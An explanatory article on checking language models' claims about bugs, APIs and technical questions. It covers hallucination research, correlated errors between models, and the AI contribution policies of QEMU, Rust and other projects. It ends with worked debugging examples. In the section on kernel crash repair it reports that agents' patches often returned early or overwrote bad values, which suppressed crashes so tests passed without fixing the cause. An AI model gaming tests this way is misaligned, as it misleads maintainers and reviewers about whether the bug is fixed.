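# Checking what language models say about bugs, technical questions and APIs in software work

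## What developers ask models, and what counts as checking the answer

Software developers ask language models many of their technical questions, such as why a program crashes, whether a setting is safe to change, or how to call a function in somebody else's code. A language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text or code in response to a request. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually looks the same as a right one. Verification means checking an answer against something other than the model's own output, such as a test run, the source code or current documentation.

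An agent is a language model that can also run commands, read files or act on other systems, so it can do some checking itself. An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions, parameters and promised behaviour through which one program uses another. Maintainers are the people who decide what enters a shared software project and are responsible for it afterwards. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that a contributor sends to the maintainers for review. A model claim is any statement of fact that a model makes about software.

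Debugging is among the most common uses of AI in software development. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 30,000 people. Among those who develop with AI, 61% use it for debugging. When developers need an answer to a question, 70% ask an AI and 83% search online.

Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, studied chat logs that developers had saved in public code repositories. They sorted 74,998 messages to two coding assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, by what the developer was trying to do. About 24% reported a failure, and 19% asked for information or advice without requesting code. People who reported failures mostly described a symptom ("table doesn't update until I refresh") or pasted an error log, and left the assistant to find the cause. Only 4% of messages asked the assistant to inspect code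 or output, but this doesn't measure how often developers check, since they can run a test without mentioning it in the chat. The sample also leans towards personal projects, because two thirds of the repositories had a single contributor.

### Three kinds of claim

Suppose a program that downloads files crashes every few hours. A model's answer contains three claims that each need a different check: the crash comes from an undersized buffer, raising the server's connection limit is safe, and the download function takes a timeout in seconds.

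The statement about the buffer is a diagnosis, a claim about what causes a failure. A developer can settle it with an experiment: find a way to trigger the crash, change only the buffer, and see whether the crash stops. The developer then restores the old buffer, and the crash should return. People tend to skip this last step, but it matters because many changes make a crash disappear without fixing its cause. For example, an extra line of logging can slow one part of a program enough to stop two operations from interfering with each other.

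The statement about the connection limit is a research claim. Such claims are about how a system works or what a change would do, and people normally look them up. A current source that applies to the company's setup settles the question. A manual for the right server is out of date if it is three versions old, and a page about the default installation may not apply if the company runs its server behind a proxy with its own limits.

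The statement about the timeout describes an API, so a developer can settle it by reading the installed version's source code or bundled documentation, or by making a short test call. Units are easy to get wrong. Python's `time.sleep(5)` waits five seconds, while JavaScript's `setTimeout(f, 5)` waits five milliseconds. A developer who sets the timeout to 2 and points the function at a server that never replies will know almost at once which unit it uses.

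Researchers call a model's claim a hallucination when it sounds reasonable but is false or refers to something that does not exist. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) draws on 60 papers to define hallucination in code as output that looks syntactically correct, or even plausible in meaning, but relies on elements that the model made up or that the context does not support. The review divides such output into three categories.

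- Factuality covers false beliefs about languages and libraries. Their example is `np.linear_regression(X, y)`, a call to a function that the numerical library NumPy does not have.
- Faithfulness covers departures from the request, as when a developer asks for a merge sort and gets a bubble sort.
- Compatibility covers code that would work somewhere else. `torch.compile()` is a real function of the machine-learning library PyTorch, but it fails on any version before 2.0.

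The NumPy call fails as soon as someone runs it. The PyTorch call fails only on a machine with the old version, so a successful run on a colleague's newer laptop can be misleading. The bubble sort sorts the list correctly but slowly, so a developer will notice the substitution only by comparing the code with the request.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) distinguish ordinary bugs from hallucinations by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without changing what it refers to. A quicksort with a wrong boundary is an ordinary bug, since the algorithm is real and the repair changes one number. Importing a nonexistent module is a hallucination, since the code can't be repaired without referring to something else.

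### Why wrong answers read like right ones

Training fits a model to text, so that it produces the kind of text that is likely to follow a request. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that this leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their argument uses a sorting task. Take a pile of plausible statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort it by the model's own probabilities, so that a statement above a certain threshold counts as valid and one below it as an error. Then, leaving aside correction terms that are usually small:

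rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in sorting

If the model's probabilities missort 10% of the mix of correct and incorrect statements, at least about 20% of what it generates will be wrong. Spelling is easy to sort because it follows patterns, but birthdays are hard because no rule leads from a name to a date. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues expect the error rate to be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth wrong.

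Much of an API is arbitrary. A library's logic doesn't determine whether a parameter is called `timeout`, `timeout_ms` or `max_wait`, and for a little-used library the training text may contain the right name once or never. The model has still learned very well what parameter names look like, so the ones it invents seem natural.

The bound applies to a base model, before its developers refine it, and it would not apply to a model that answered "I don't know". But common tests discourage that answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Human raters also discourage abstaining. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to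 hedged ones, and training then rewards the confident tone.

Other errors occur because the model lacks information. Its training text stops at some date, and libraries keep changing after it. The text also leaves out the developer's own setup, including the installed versions, the company's server configuration and what the private code does. Gao and colleagues list mismatched API versions, missing dependencies and private codebases among the sources of trouble. An agent with access to the project's files can get some of this information if it opens them, while a model in a chat window has only what the developer pastes in.

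The question itself may contain a mistake. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports, and adds a model-written suggestion to each that is plausible but wrong, such as "I think the issue is in...". The tasks stayed solvable and the agents could ignore the suggestions, but the scores of five recent models fell by 9% to 21% relative to their normal level. Claude Opus 4.8 went from solving 90% of the bugs to 75.5%. In another run, the researchers ordered agents to follow the bad suggestion every time, and the agents still solved 50% to 61% of the tasks because they ran the tests and corrected themselves.

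In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five models buggy Python programs with a confident instruction that blamed the wrong place in the code. The models produced worse repairs than with a correct instruction, and the three open models did worse than with no diagnosis. Yet when the researchers asked the same models only whether the instruction was correct, they mostly classified it as incorrect. All five ran with little or no extended reasoning, so the main comparison might turn out differently under other settings, though more reasoning did not improve the repairs in a smaller follow-up. A developer with a hunch about a bug probably does better to ask the model whether the hunch is right before asking for a fix based on it.

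### From weak evidence to strong

Evidence for a model claim comes in grades. From weakest to strongest:

1. The model repeats the claim.
2. A second model agrees.
3. A source supports it.
4. Execution shows it.
5. A person who knows the system confirms it.

Asking "are you sure?" or starting a fresh chat mostly samples the same system again. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which graduate students put each question to a model 50 times. On hard multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 often gave the same option in at least 80% of its tries, and in 48% of those cases the option was wrong. Consistent answers were right somewhat more often than inconsistent ones, so repetition gives a little information. GPT-4.1 is an old model and science questions are not code, but the reason for the result also applies to code, because whatever misled the model the first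 time is still present when it is asked again.

A second model from another company is less independent than it looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas picking randomly among the wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a larger overlap on legal questions, with models that failed a question picking the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

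This is probably because the models learned from much the same text. If a thousand old tutorials use a parameter that a library has since dropped, every model has probably trained on them. Direct evidence on code is consistent with this. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) asked o3-mini whether code from other models would run. It caught between 9% and 45% of the faulty programs written by Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, depending on the test set and which model wrote the code. Pyright, an ordinary tool that compares code with a library's definitions, caught at least as many for every combination of model and test set, though generally with more false positives (reported problems that aren't real). All of these models are old, and a current model might be a much better judge.

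*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) looked for questions that every model gets wrong. About 5% of the questions on a mathematics test fit that description, but at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions. So at least one model usually has the correct answer, and the difficulty is picking it out. In the study of Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. For a developer, this makes disagreement between models more useful than agreement. When two models contradict each other, at least one is wrong and the developer knows where to look, whereas a claim they agree on still needs to be checked.

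A written source is a better check because its content does not depend on the model, assuming the source exists and a person wrote it. In the Stack Overflow survey, 93% of developers tied their trust in an AI's answer to attribution. But a link only counts as a check once somebody has opened it and found the claim there, for the right version of the software. A library's own source code or release notes are better sources than a blog post about them.

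Running the code goes further, since it shows what the program does on this machine with this input, but it doesn't test the explanation that came with the code. Dasu and colleagues gave models impossible requests, and 43% of the resulting hallucinations were programs that would compile and run, with the falsehood only in the comments or the surrounding text. The requests were deliberately impossible, so the share in everyday work is probably different. Still, a developer who believes a false explanation of working code will base the next change on it.

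A person who knows the system can supply facts that no test or manual contains, such as that the billing service relies on the old connection limit, or that somebody added the strange-looking delay after an outage. Developers seem to agree on where to find specific answers. In the same survey, 72% turn to the people they work with, 63% to the code and 60% to documentation. That order is a rule of thumb, and the best source depends on the kind of claim. A two-second experiment is a more reliable way to check whether a timeout is in seconds than a maintainer's memory. But a colleague's knowledge is often the only evidence that fully covers whether a setting is safe to change in a live system.

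### Who pays for the check

A model can produce a claim in seconds that may take hours to refute. To test a report that a certain function overflows when a header is too long, for example, a maintainer has to find the function, trace every path that leads to it, build the program and construct a long header. A crash proves that the bug is real, but if nothing happens, the maintainer may have tried the wrong header. A false report can therefore take more work to deal with than a true one.

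A person who passes on an unchecked claim leaves the checking to whoever receives it, such as the maintainer who reads the bug report, the reviewer of the pull request, or the colleague on call when a changed setting takes a server down. The problem grows with the number of claims. If a contributor generates twenty reports in ten minutes and each takes an hour to refute, refuting them all takes someone else half a working week.

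Those figures are only an illustration, and the survey evidence on the imbalance is indirect. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that in the 2025 edition of the developer survey, 66% of respondents had trouble with AI answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% found that debugging AI-generated code takes more time. These are developers' impressions of their own work with AI. They do not measure how long it takes to refute a false claim from a stranger, when the receiver has even less context to start with.

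The sender is usually in the best position to check a model's claim, because they have the machine where the failure occurred, know what information the model had, and can still drop the claim before it takes up anyone else's time. A reproducer, a small input or program that triggers the bug every time or at a known rate, can cut the receiver's work from an afternoon to a minute. Projects such as QEMU and Rust have written rules about what contributors may send and what they must do first.

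## What QEMU, Rust and other projects require

QEMU is a free program that imitates one kind of computer on another and runs virtual machines. Its contributors send proposed changes, called patches, to a mailing list where maintainers review them.

In June 2025 QEMU decided, for legal reasons, to refuse any patch that contains AI-generated content. Contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code. Berrangé, in *[PATCH v5 3/3] docs*, argued that nobody could credibly certify this for a model's output while its copyright status was unsettled. Reviewers would also reject patches they merely suspected of containing AI-generated content. When another developer, Michael Tsirkin, asked what "suspected" meant, Berrangé replied that a reviewer might see obvious signs of hallucination, or of "slop" (careless AI output), that the contributor had not declared.

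QEMU's *Code provenance*, which contained the ban, still allowed contributors to use AI to research APIs and algorithms, analyse code and debug, provided they kept the output out of their submissions. One developer on the QEMU mailing list (2025) justified this exemption on the grounds that research, brainstorming and analysis are not contribution activities. Bonzini, in *docs/code-provenance*, later renamed the policy to make clear that it covered generated content, regardless of the tools a contributor used privately.

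A contributor could therefore ask a model why an emulated network card loses packets, believe a false answer and write a useless fix by hand without breaking any rule. The ban protected QEMU from copyright trouble, but reviewers still had to catch the false belief through ordinary review.

### A test that fails for the right reason

In May 2026, Bonzini (2026), in *[PATCH v2] docs/devel*, proposed replacing the ban with a policy that allowed AI in four kinds of patch: mechanical changes, bug fixes of up to 20 lines, documentation and comments, and tests. Models had improved, and other projects had accepted AI-assisted work without serious legal trouble. QEMU could easily remove these kinds of patch if a copyright problem emerged later. The limits were also meant to protect reviewers, who can no longer assume that the sender has thought through every line.

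Contributors had to fact-check every technical detail in documentation and confirm that each test exercises the intended behaviour. For a regression test, which should fail while a bug is present and pass once it is fixed, they also had to confirm that it "fails without the code under test and passes for the right reason".

For example, suppose that `parse_size("2k")` should return 2048 but returns 2. A model supplies a fix and this test:

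```python
def test_suffix():
    assert parse_size("2k")
```

The test passes with the fix. It also passes without it, because Python treats any number except zero as true, so it is no evidence of anything. A second attempt looks better:

```python
def test_suffix():
    assert parse_size("2k", base=1024) == 2048
```

This test does fail without the fix, but for the wrong reason. The fix introduced the `base` parameter, so the old function rejects the call before it parses anything. The test would fail on the old code even if the bug had never existed. A sound test calls `parse_size("2k")` exactly as users do and compares the result with 2048. To check it, a developer can take these steps:

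1. Set the fix aside and keep the test. If the fix is an uncommitted change to `parser.py`, `git stash push -- parser.py` does this.
2. Run the test and read the failure message. It should show the reported symptom, here `assert 2 == 2048`. A complaint about an unknown parameter or a missing file means that the test isn't reaching the bug.
3. Restore the fix with `git stash pop` and run the test again. It should pass.
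4. Try a value that doesn't appear in the test, such as `"3k"`, in case the fix handles only the one that does.

For mechanical changes, Bonzini preferred deterministic tools, which make the same edit every time, and suggested asking the model for help with the tool. Using a tool also makes the result easier to check. A developer can read a ten-line script that renames a function everywhere, but if a model edits 400 calls one by one, it might get one wrong, and the developer may have to review every edit to find the mistake.

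The proposal also introduced a label for commit messages, the notes that accompany each change. If a model produced or substantially shaped a patch, the contributor would add a line such as `AI-used-for: tests, docs` or `AI-used-for: research`. The research label matters most for model claims, because reviewers can learn from it that something the contributor believes about an API or an algorithm may have come from a model, even though a person wrote all the code. The label alone doesn't identify the belief, but the proposal let contributors add an explanation in parentheses. With something like "research (whether the callback can run twice)", a reviewer would know what to check.

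An earlier version, QEMU's *[PATCH] docs/devel*, gave a second reason for the wording, which is that the more common label is "Assisted-by", so a contributor who writes "AI-used-for" has probably read QEMU's policy. This is weak evidence now that agents can read a project's rules and add the right label.

### Who checks the documentation?

Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, was least enthusiastic about allowing AI to write documentation. He pointed out that code at least has to compile and pass tests, while for documentation "the only guardrails are human eyeballs". He also argued that documentation should record what the developers intended, and that a model can't recover this from the code.

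If a function is supposed to return -1 on failure but mistakenly returns 0, a model that reads the code will document that it returns 0 on failure. A developer who later looks up the return value will find that the manual and the code agree, and conclude that nothing is wrong. Because the model wrote the manual from the code, the manual repeats the bug and no longer provides an independent check.

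Bonzini agreed with both observations. He had already written what he called a "rather scathing" review of a colleague's experiment with unedited AI documentation. But he still saw some uses for AI documentation, such as moving knowledge from QEMU's tests into its manuals and commenting every function in QEMU's Rust code. Rust's tools can run the examples in such comments as tests, so Maydell's point is a little too strong for examples, though it holds for the surrounding prose, which no compiler checks.

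Tsirkin replied that AI was a great help to people who aren't native English writers. Maydell objected to asking a model to draft documentation from scratch, but not to a contributor writing the text and asking a model to correct the grammar or translate it. The distinction also makes sense for verification, because someone who wrote the original can compare the corrected version with what they meant.

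Maydell also questioned a clause that let individual maintainers approve larger AI-generated changes. He argued that a maintainer can volunteer for extra review work, but the copyright risk falls on the whole project, so the limit should apply to the whole project. Bonzini answered with cases in which a person supplies the design and the model fills in routine code.

### QEMU loosens its rule on code and tightens its rule on messages

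Bug reports to QEMU had become hard to handle. Bennée (2026) wrote in September, in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, that the number had begun to climb around March. One account filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. Careless reports had become harder to recognise, and the developers had to debate how much effort to spend on them because they worried about missing real bugs.

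One report was nearly 4,000 words long and came with a program written to trigger the bug. It concerned migration, in which QEMU moves a virtual machine to another host by sending its state as a stream of data. It took a while to work out from the report that the receiving side aborts if somebody corrupts the stream. Even with all this detail, Bennée couldn't tell whether the bug was critical and expected that a migration expert would have to look at it.

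Bennée asked people who use models to disclose the use, review the text, and cut passages that add nothing or speculate about the cause. He did not ask them to stop using models. If an agent has built an elaborate test program, the reporter should have the agent rewrite it in QEMU's own test framework, so that developers can run it like any other test. He also suggested proposing a fix, partly because the attempt can show that the diagnosis is wrong. If the patch grows into a redesign of half the codebase, the model's account of how the code works is probably wrong.

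A report can also describe a real crash but misjudge its importance. One part of QEMU, called TCG, translates one processor's instructions into another's. TCG was never designed to withstand attacks, and QEMU excludes it from its security boundary. If a model finds a memory error there and calls it a vulnerability, the error may be real, but by QEMU's definition it is an ordinary bug. A reporter can check this on QEMU's security page before filing.

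In December 2026 QEMU replaced its ban on AI-generated code, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026). The new rules accept such code under certain conditions, with the AI-used-for label, and hold the submitter responsible for it. They don't yet cover large changes, because the developers couldn't agree on them.

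But the rules for messages became stricter. They now forbid AI-generated messages and descriptions, and only a person may write to maintainers, file an issue, comment or open a pull request. Contributors may use AI to correct text they wrote themselves, and they may quote the output of automated bug-finding tools. In September, Bennée had still accepted AI-written reports if the reporter disclosed and edited them.

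OpenNET doesn't mention the 20-line limit from the May proposal, or the duties to fact-check documentation and to watch a test fail. Its link to the new rules leads to `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions for AI agents that Bennée (2026), in *[PATCH v4 00/12] AI policy update, AGENTS.md and associated skills*, had proposed in May. The file is worth reading for the exact wording, even for contributors who don't use an agent.

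### Rust: verify the bug yourself

In August 2026, five Rust Project teams adopted the project's *LLM Usage Policy* for rust-lang/rust, the repository that holds the Rust programming language's compiler and standard library. The policy lets contributors use a model however they like as long as nobody else sees the output. For example, they can ask it questions about the code, have it summarise a long discussion, or learn from several solutions it suggests before writing their own.

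Contributors may also use a model to discover bugs, on the condition that they personally verify each bug and disclose how they found it. A reviewer who uses a model to look for flaws in somebody's pull request has the same duties. The report itself must be in the contributor's own words. They may include clearly marked quotations from the model, but the rest has to stand on its own without them. A report that follows these rules might read:

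> I found this with an LLM and reproduced it myself. The attached 12-line program crashes the compiler in all ten runs on today's nightly build but compiles normally on the last stable release. According to the LLM, the new cache causes the crash, but I haven't tested that.

The first three sentences describe what the reporter did and saw. In the last, the reporter repeats a diagnosis and says that it is only the model's. By Bennée's standard, the reporter should delete that sentence because it is speculation about the cause. The maintainer would lose little, because the program shows the crash even without the diagnosis.

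The Rust Project's more detailed guide for developers, *Writing LLM-created code*, warns against relying on a model as a source of truth and directs contributors to check their understanding against the existing code, documentation and tests. Models give better advice when the developer tells them to read those materials first. As in QEMU's proposal, contributors who fix a bug must verify that their test fails before the change and passes after it.

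The guide also lists questions for authors to answer before they open a pull request, including what causes the bug, why the test triggers it, and what they are still unsure about. They may start by asking the model, but they should be able to explain the answers themselves. Admitting uncertainty is fine, since the reviewers would much rather help than work out where someone guessed wrong.

In *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, Nelson (2026) explains why the project wanted rules. A polished, well-tested pull request used to show that somebody had spent time on the change and understood it. It no longer does, and reviewers had 1,281 open pull requests to deal with. Some contributors had also written "Verification: git diff --check" in their descriptions. That command looks for stray spaces and conflict markers, so completely broken code can pass it, but the line looks to a hurried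 reviewer like evidence that somebody checked the code.

Rust allows AI-written code only as an experiment, and only if a reviewer has agreed in advance. It keeps such code away from areas where a mistake could break soundness, Rust's guarantee that ordinary code cannot corrupt memory. The policy's stated reason is that models are very good at writing plausible code, while soundness is hard to test. The policy also bans model-written documentation and error messages, which is close to what Maydell wanted for QEMU. Both are strictest about work that would be hardest to check automatically.

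### Where the duty begins

QEMU and Rust mostly restrict a model's claims only once they reach another person, and other projects have similar rules. The *AI policy for development* (2026) of PPSSPP, an emulator for a handheld games console, allows AI for research, coding and reverse engineering, but communication with the team must come from a human. AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a template that any project can copy, lets contributors use what they like on their own machines but forbids them to report problems that they have not reproduced. A draft policy for LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, applied to bug reports, security reports and review comments as well as code. It called low-quality contributions sent without review "extractive" because they use up maintainers' time.

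It makes sense to draw the line here, because this is the point where somebody else has to do the checking. It is also the only practical place, since maintainers can't see what people ask a model in private.

A few projects go further. Open Source Says No, a catalogue of AI bans, listed 22 projects in November 2026. Most of the bans it quotes cover generated content, but the maintainers of stb, a collection of small C libraries, also refuse code and bug reports that an AI has reviewed or analysed. A developer who finds a genuine crash in stb and reproduces it by hand is not allowed to report it after asking a model to double-check the explanation. The maintainers avoid many bad reports this way, but they will also miss some good ones. The mapping project QGIS may also become stricter. *Add QEP428* (nyalldawson, 2026) proposed a formal policy of "NOT ALLOWED" after a discussion among QGIS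 developers in September.

A model's false claim can still get into a project without anybody quoting the model. For example, a model may wrongly tell a contributor that a lock is unnecessary, and the contributor then submits code without it. Rules on authorship don't cover this, because the contributor did write the code. Rust holds contributors responsible for everything they submit and doesn't let them blame the model. *AI usage* (2026), a file from Pigweed, a Google project for embedded software, likewise requires contributors to understand both the problem and the solution and to be able to argue about them, and it doesn't accept "AI said so" as an argument.

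### Disclosure, quotation and judgement

The rules differ most on whether contributors should mention AI and whether they may post what it wrote.

| Rules | Must contributors disclose AI use? | May they post AI-written text? |
|---|---|---|
| QEMU since December 2026, according to OpenNET | Yes, with a label for AI-generated code | Only grammar corrections and quoted output from bug-finding tools |
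| Rust Project | Yes, including for bugs found with a model | Only as a marked quotation beside their own words |
| PPSSPP | Yes, if an agent or automated tool opens the pull request | No, communication must come from the human |
| AI Contribution Policies template | No, such notes are forbidden | No |

Linux's maintainers, in contrast to Rust's, ruled in October 2026 that contributors no longer have to declare their use of language models, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026).

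Part of the disagreement is probably about what disclosure is for. If a label only records that AI took part, a reviewer learns less from it as more people use AI, and nothing once it appears on almost every patch. The Rust Project's guide gives a bare "Generated with Claude Code" as an example of bad disclosure. In one of its good examples, the author explains that a model traced a caching fault to one line by comparing the headers from two services, then read the history to learn why the line had been added, and made the change. A reviewer can repeat that comparison. According to the guide, it matters whether the model came up with the idea or only carried it out, but not which model the contributor used.

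Projects also disagree about posting an AI analysis that somebody has checked. Such an analysis can be useful. Bennée found that as agents improved, they got better at filling in the details on QEMU's report form, and that their reports usually included a test case and an example command. But a maintainer can't tell from the text whether anybody checked it, and has to read it either way. Nelson objects to pasting review comments into a model and pasting its answers back, because reviewers who wanted a model's opinion could get it themselves. That is a good argument against pasting an explanation, but a weaker one against posting a reproducer, which a maintainer can run without trusting its source.

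Rust also sets rules for reviewers, who can never accept or reject a change on the basis of an AI review alone. Approved review bots may comment, but a comment can't hold up a pull request until a human reviewer endorses it and becomes responsible for the analysis. The LLVM draft similarly let reviewers use AI for feedback but not for the final decision on a contribution. QEMU's developers have experimented with models that route incoming bugs to the right person, who then decides what to do. A misrouted bug wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but a model allowed to close reports could dismiss a real bug.

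### Rules that nobody can enforce

A maintainer can't see whether a contributor reproduced a bug or only wrote that they did. The Rust Project acknowledges that it can't enforce many of the clauses in its policy. The clauses are meant to remove plausible deniability. Before the policy, somebody who pasted a model's answer into a bug report could say they didn't know it was a problem. Now contributors have to choose between following the rule and knowingly breaking it. Nelson adds that a clear rule lets moderators identify a violation from what somebody did, and consider their intentions only when deciding how to respond.

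The penalties follow the same reasoning. Lying about AI use breaks the project's code of conduct and leads first to a warning, then possibly to a ban. For other violations, reviewers usually tell the author what to fix, or close the pull request if the problem is serious.

Under the policy, reviewers also should not investigate suspected AI use themselves or treat style as evidence of it. The people most likely to be falsely accused are those who speak English as a second language, neurodivergent people, and those who tend to over-explain. A reviewer with doubts should report them privately to the moderators. By contrast, QEMU's old rule let reviewers refuse a patch on suspicion. The template from AI Contribution Policies lets maintainers close, without a detailed explanation, any contribution they believe is AI-generated, and includes an advance apology for mistakes. Rejecting contributions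 on suspicion saves time, but it can shut out honest contributors whose writing resembles a model's.

Reviewers can often check the content of a patch or bug report without deciding whether AI wrote it. Berrangé included hallucinations among the signs of AI use, and a call to a function that doesn't exist is a good reason to reject a patch whoever wrote it. Smooth prose and too many headings don't show whether a reported bug is real.

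One of Rust's limits is simple enough for a program to enforce. If more than half of the pull requests merged in a six-week window are AI-created, the project stops merging AI-created ones for at least ten days and doesn't resume until the share falls below half. The count relies on a label, so it is accurate only if contributors are honest about using AI.

Some duties to verify are easier for a maintainer to confirm than others. A maintainer can confirm that a test fails without the fix by removing the fix and running the test, and a project could automate this for every pull request. A reproducer lets the maintainer see the bug directly, whether or not the reporter ran it first. But a maintainer can't tell whether a contributor fact-checked a page of documentation without checking the facts again. Contributors can make this easier by citing the source file and line behind each technical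 statement, so that the maintainer doesn't have to search for the relevant code.

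## Debugging: SwiftTerm's pull requests and how to test a claimed cause

SwiftTerm is an open-source library for building terminals, the windows where people type commands. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), its maintainer, Miguel de Icaza, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI.

De Icaza first noticed AI-written changes in forks, the copies of a project that users modify for themselves. Most of these early patches covered up a symptom and left a deeper bug in place. For example, if text lands in the wrong column after a window resize, a patch that redraws the screen after every resize hides the misplaced text. But the terminal still stores the wrong cursor position and reports it to the next program that requests it. In one fork, somebody had apparently told an agent to fix every open issue in the project. He found none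 of the results worth merging.

He also met people he calls "Promptsplainers". They ask a model about a bug, receive a confident explanation, and defend it against maintainers who have known the code for years. When a maintainer points out a flaw, they paste the comment into the chat and post the model's reply. Rust's Nelson also objects to this habit.

The patches have improved over the past year, and de Icaza now finds that they usually land "in the right ballpark". Agents still tend to take the shortest path to a passing test. Before he reads a patch line by line, he has models from two companies review it, and they often find broken APIs and side effects that would take him hours to trace. The Rust Project's guide also recommends that contributors have a different model critically review a change before they publish it. De Icaza values even flawed pull requests because each one comes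 from a user who ran into a real problem, whether or not the user explained it correctly.

Neil (2026) writes in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* that his project receives far more pull requests than issues, and that the issues often come with an AI-generated analysis. The maintainer then has to judge both whether the failure is real and whether the analysis is right. A wrong analysis can be worse than none if it leads the maintainer to look in the wrong place.

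### Why a working fix is weak evidence for a diagnosis

A failure can go away after a patch even if the explanation behind the patch is wrong. The patch might have hidden the symptom or changed the timing, or something else might have changed along with it.

A study of Linux kernel crashes shows how common the first of these is. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) gave agents 534 crashes found by an automated testing tool. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74% of them, but only about 20% of its patches had the same structure and logic as the kernel developers' own fixes. A language model made that comparison, and it had agreed with human reviewers about 90% of the time on an earlier set of patches. Since a patch can be correct without resembling the developers' version, the share of valid fixes is somewhere between 20% and 74%.

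Some of the other patches returned from a function early, before it reached the check that failed. Others overwrote a bad value with a valid one, so the kernel kept running as if no error had occurred. In a separate comparison with Gemini 3 Pro, the researchers let the agent test whether its patched kernel still crashed. The share of crashes it stopped rose from 58% to 75%, but the share of patches that matched the developers' stayed at 15%. Some of the gain therefore probably came from suppressing crashes more effectively.

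An older experiment with GPT-4o had a similar result. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) examined 31 patches that prevented a crash and judged that 14 had little or nothing in common with the correct fix.

A passing test is better evidence if it checks what the program should do, not only that it keeps running. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) covers repairs to ordinary bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a set of issues from Python projects with their own tests. Of 50 passing patches from one agent, 43 behaved like the developers' fix, and the other seven missed part of what the developers intended. For a second agent, the numbers were 45 and five.

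When a program does several things at once, some bugs depend on timing. *Parallel Software and Quality Assurance* describes two tasks that almost never overlap when both processors run at full speed, but always overlap when one runs at half speed. The computer maker Sequent used to test its software on machines with mismatched processors to bring out such bugs. Any patch that slightly changes the speed of one task can hide them. Trying to track down a bug can also make its symptoms change or vanish, as McKenney (2023) discusses in *Hunting Heisenbugs*.

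A patch can also get credit for a fix that came from another change. Suppose an agent edits a function to stop a crash and then rebuilds the whole project. If an outdated compiled file was causing the crash, the rebuild fixed it and the edit had no effect.

A correct fix can also look like a failure. After ten attempts per bug, 52 of the kernel crashes remained unsolved. Huang and colleagues found that in some of them, the patch had fixed the original crash, but the same input then triggered an older, unrelated bug. A developer should therefore check not only whether the test passes, but also whether the error message and the stack trace (the list of function calls that led to the crash) match the original ones.

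### Testing a diagnosis step by step

Consider a program that shrinks photos into thumbnails, with two workers running at the same time. Each worker calls this function:

```python
def convert(photo):
    shrink(photo, "tmp.png")
    os.rename("tmp.png", "thumbs/" + photo.name)
    stats.finished += 1
```

A test converts 100 photos and checks that the counter `stats.finished` reaches 100. In about one run out of five it stops at 99.

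A model's diagnosis is a race, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first. In this account, both workers sometimes read the counter as 57 and both write back 58, so one thumbnail goes uncounted. The failures stop after the model puts a lock around the whole function, which lets only one worker run it at a time.

The explanation is plausible, but the scratch file, `tmp.png`, could also be the cause, because both workers use it. If the second worker overwrites the file before the first has renamed it, the first worker's rename removes the only copy. The second worker then has no file to rename, so the program logs an error and skips the photo, and the counter again stops at 99. A lock around the whole function prevents this too.

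A developer can find out which explanation is right as follows:

1. Reproduce the failure on the unchanged code, and record the exact message and how often it appears. Here the test fails in 20 of 100 runs, each time with 99 instead of 100.
2. Before changing anything, write down what the diagnosis predicts. If the counter loses an update, all 100 thumbnails should be on the disk even when the counter stops at 99.
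3. Look for a prediction that a rival cause would not share. If the workers collide over the scratch file, one thumbnail is missing, so a failing run that started with an empty folder leaves only 99 files.
4. Change only the suspected cause. The model's lock covers too much, so the developer moves it to the last line, where it protects only the counter. If the diagnosis is right, the failures still stop. If the scratch file is to blame, they continue at about one in five.
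5. Confirm that the regression test fails before the change and passes after it, as QEMU's proposal and the Rust Project's guide demand. The failure before the change should be the one from step 1.
6. Take the fix out again and check that the failure returns at about its old rate. If it doesn't, something else has changed in the meantime, such as a library version or the load on the machine.

Counting the files is the easiest of these checks because it needs one failing run and no change to the code. It can immediately refute the model's explanation.

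Thinking of a rival cause is often the hard part, and a model can help. The developer can ask it for two other causes that would produce the same message, and for an observation that would tell them apart. It doesn't matter where the suggestions come from, because the developer uses an experiment to choose between them.

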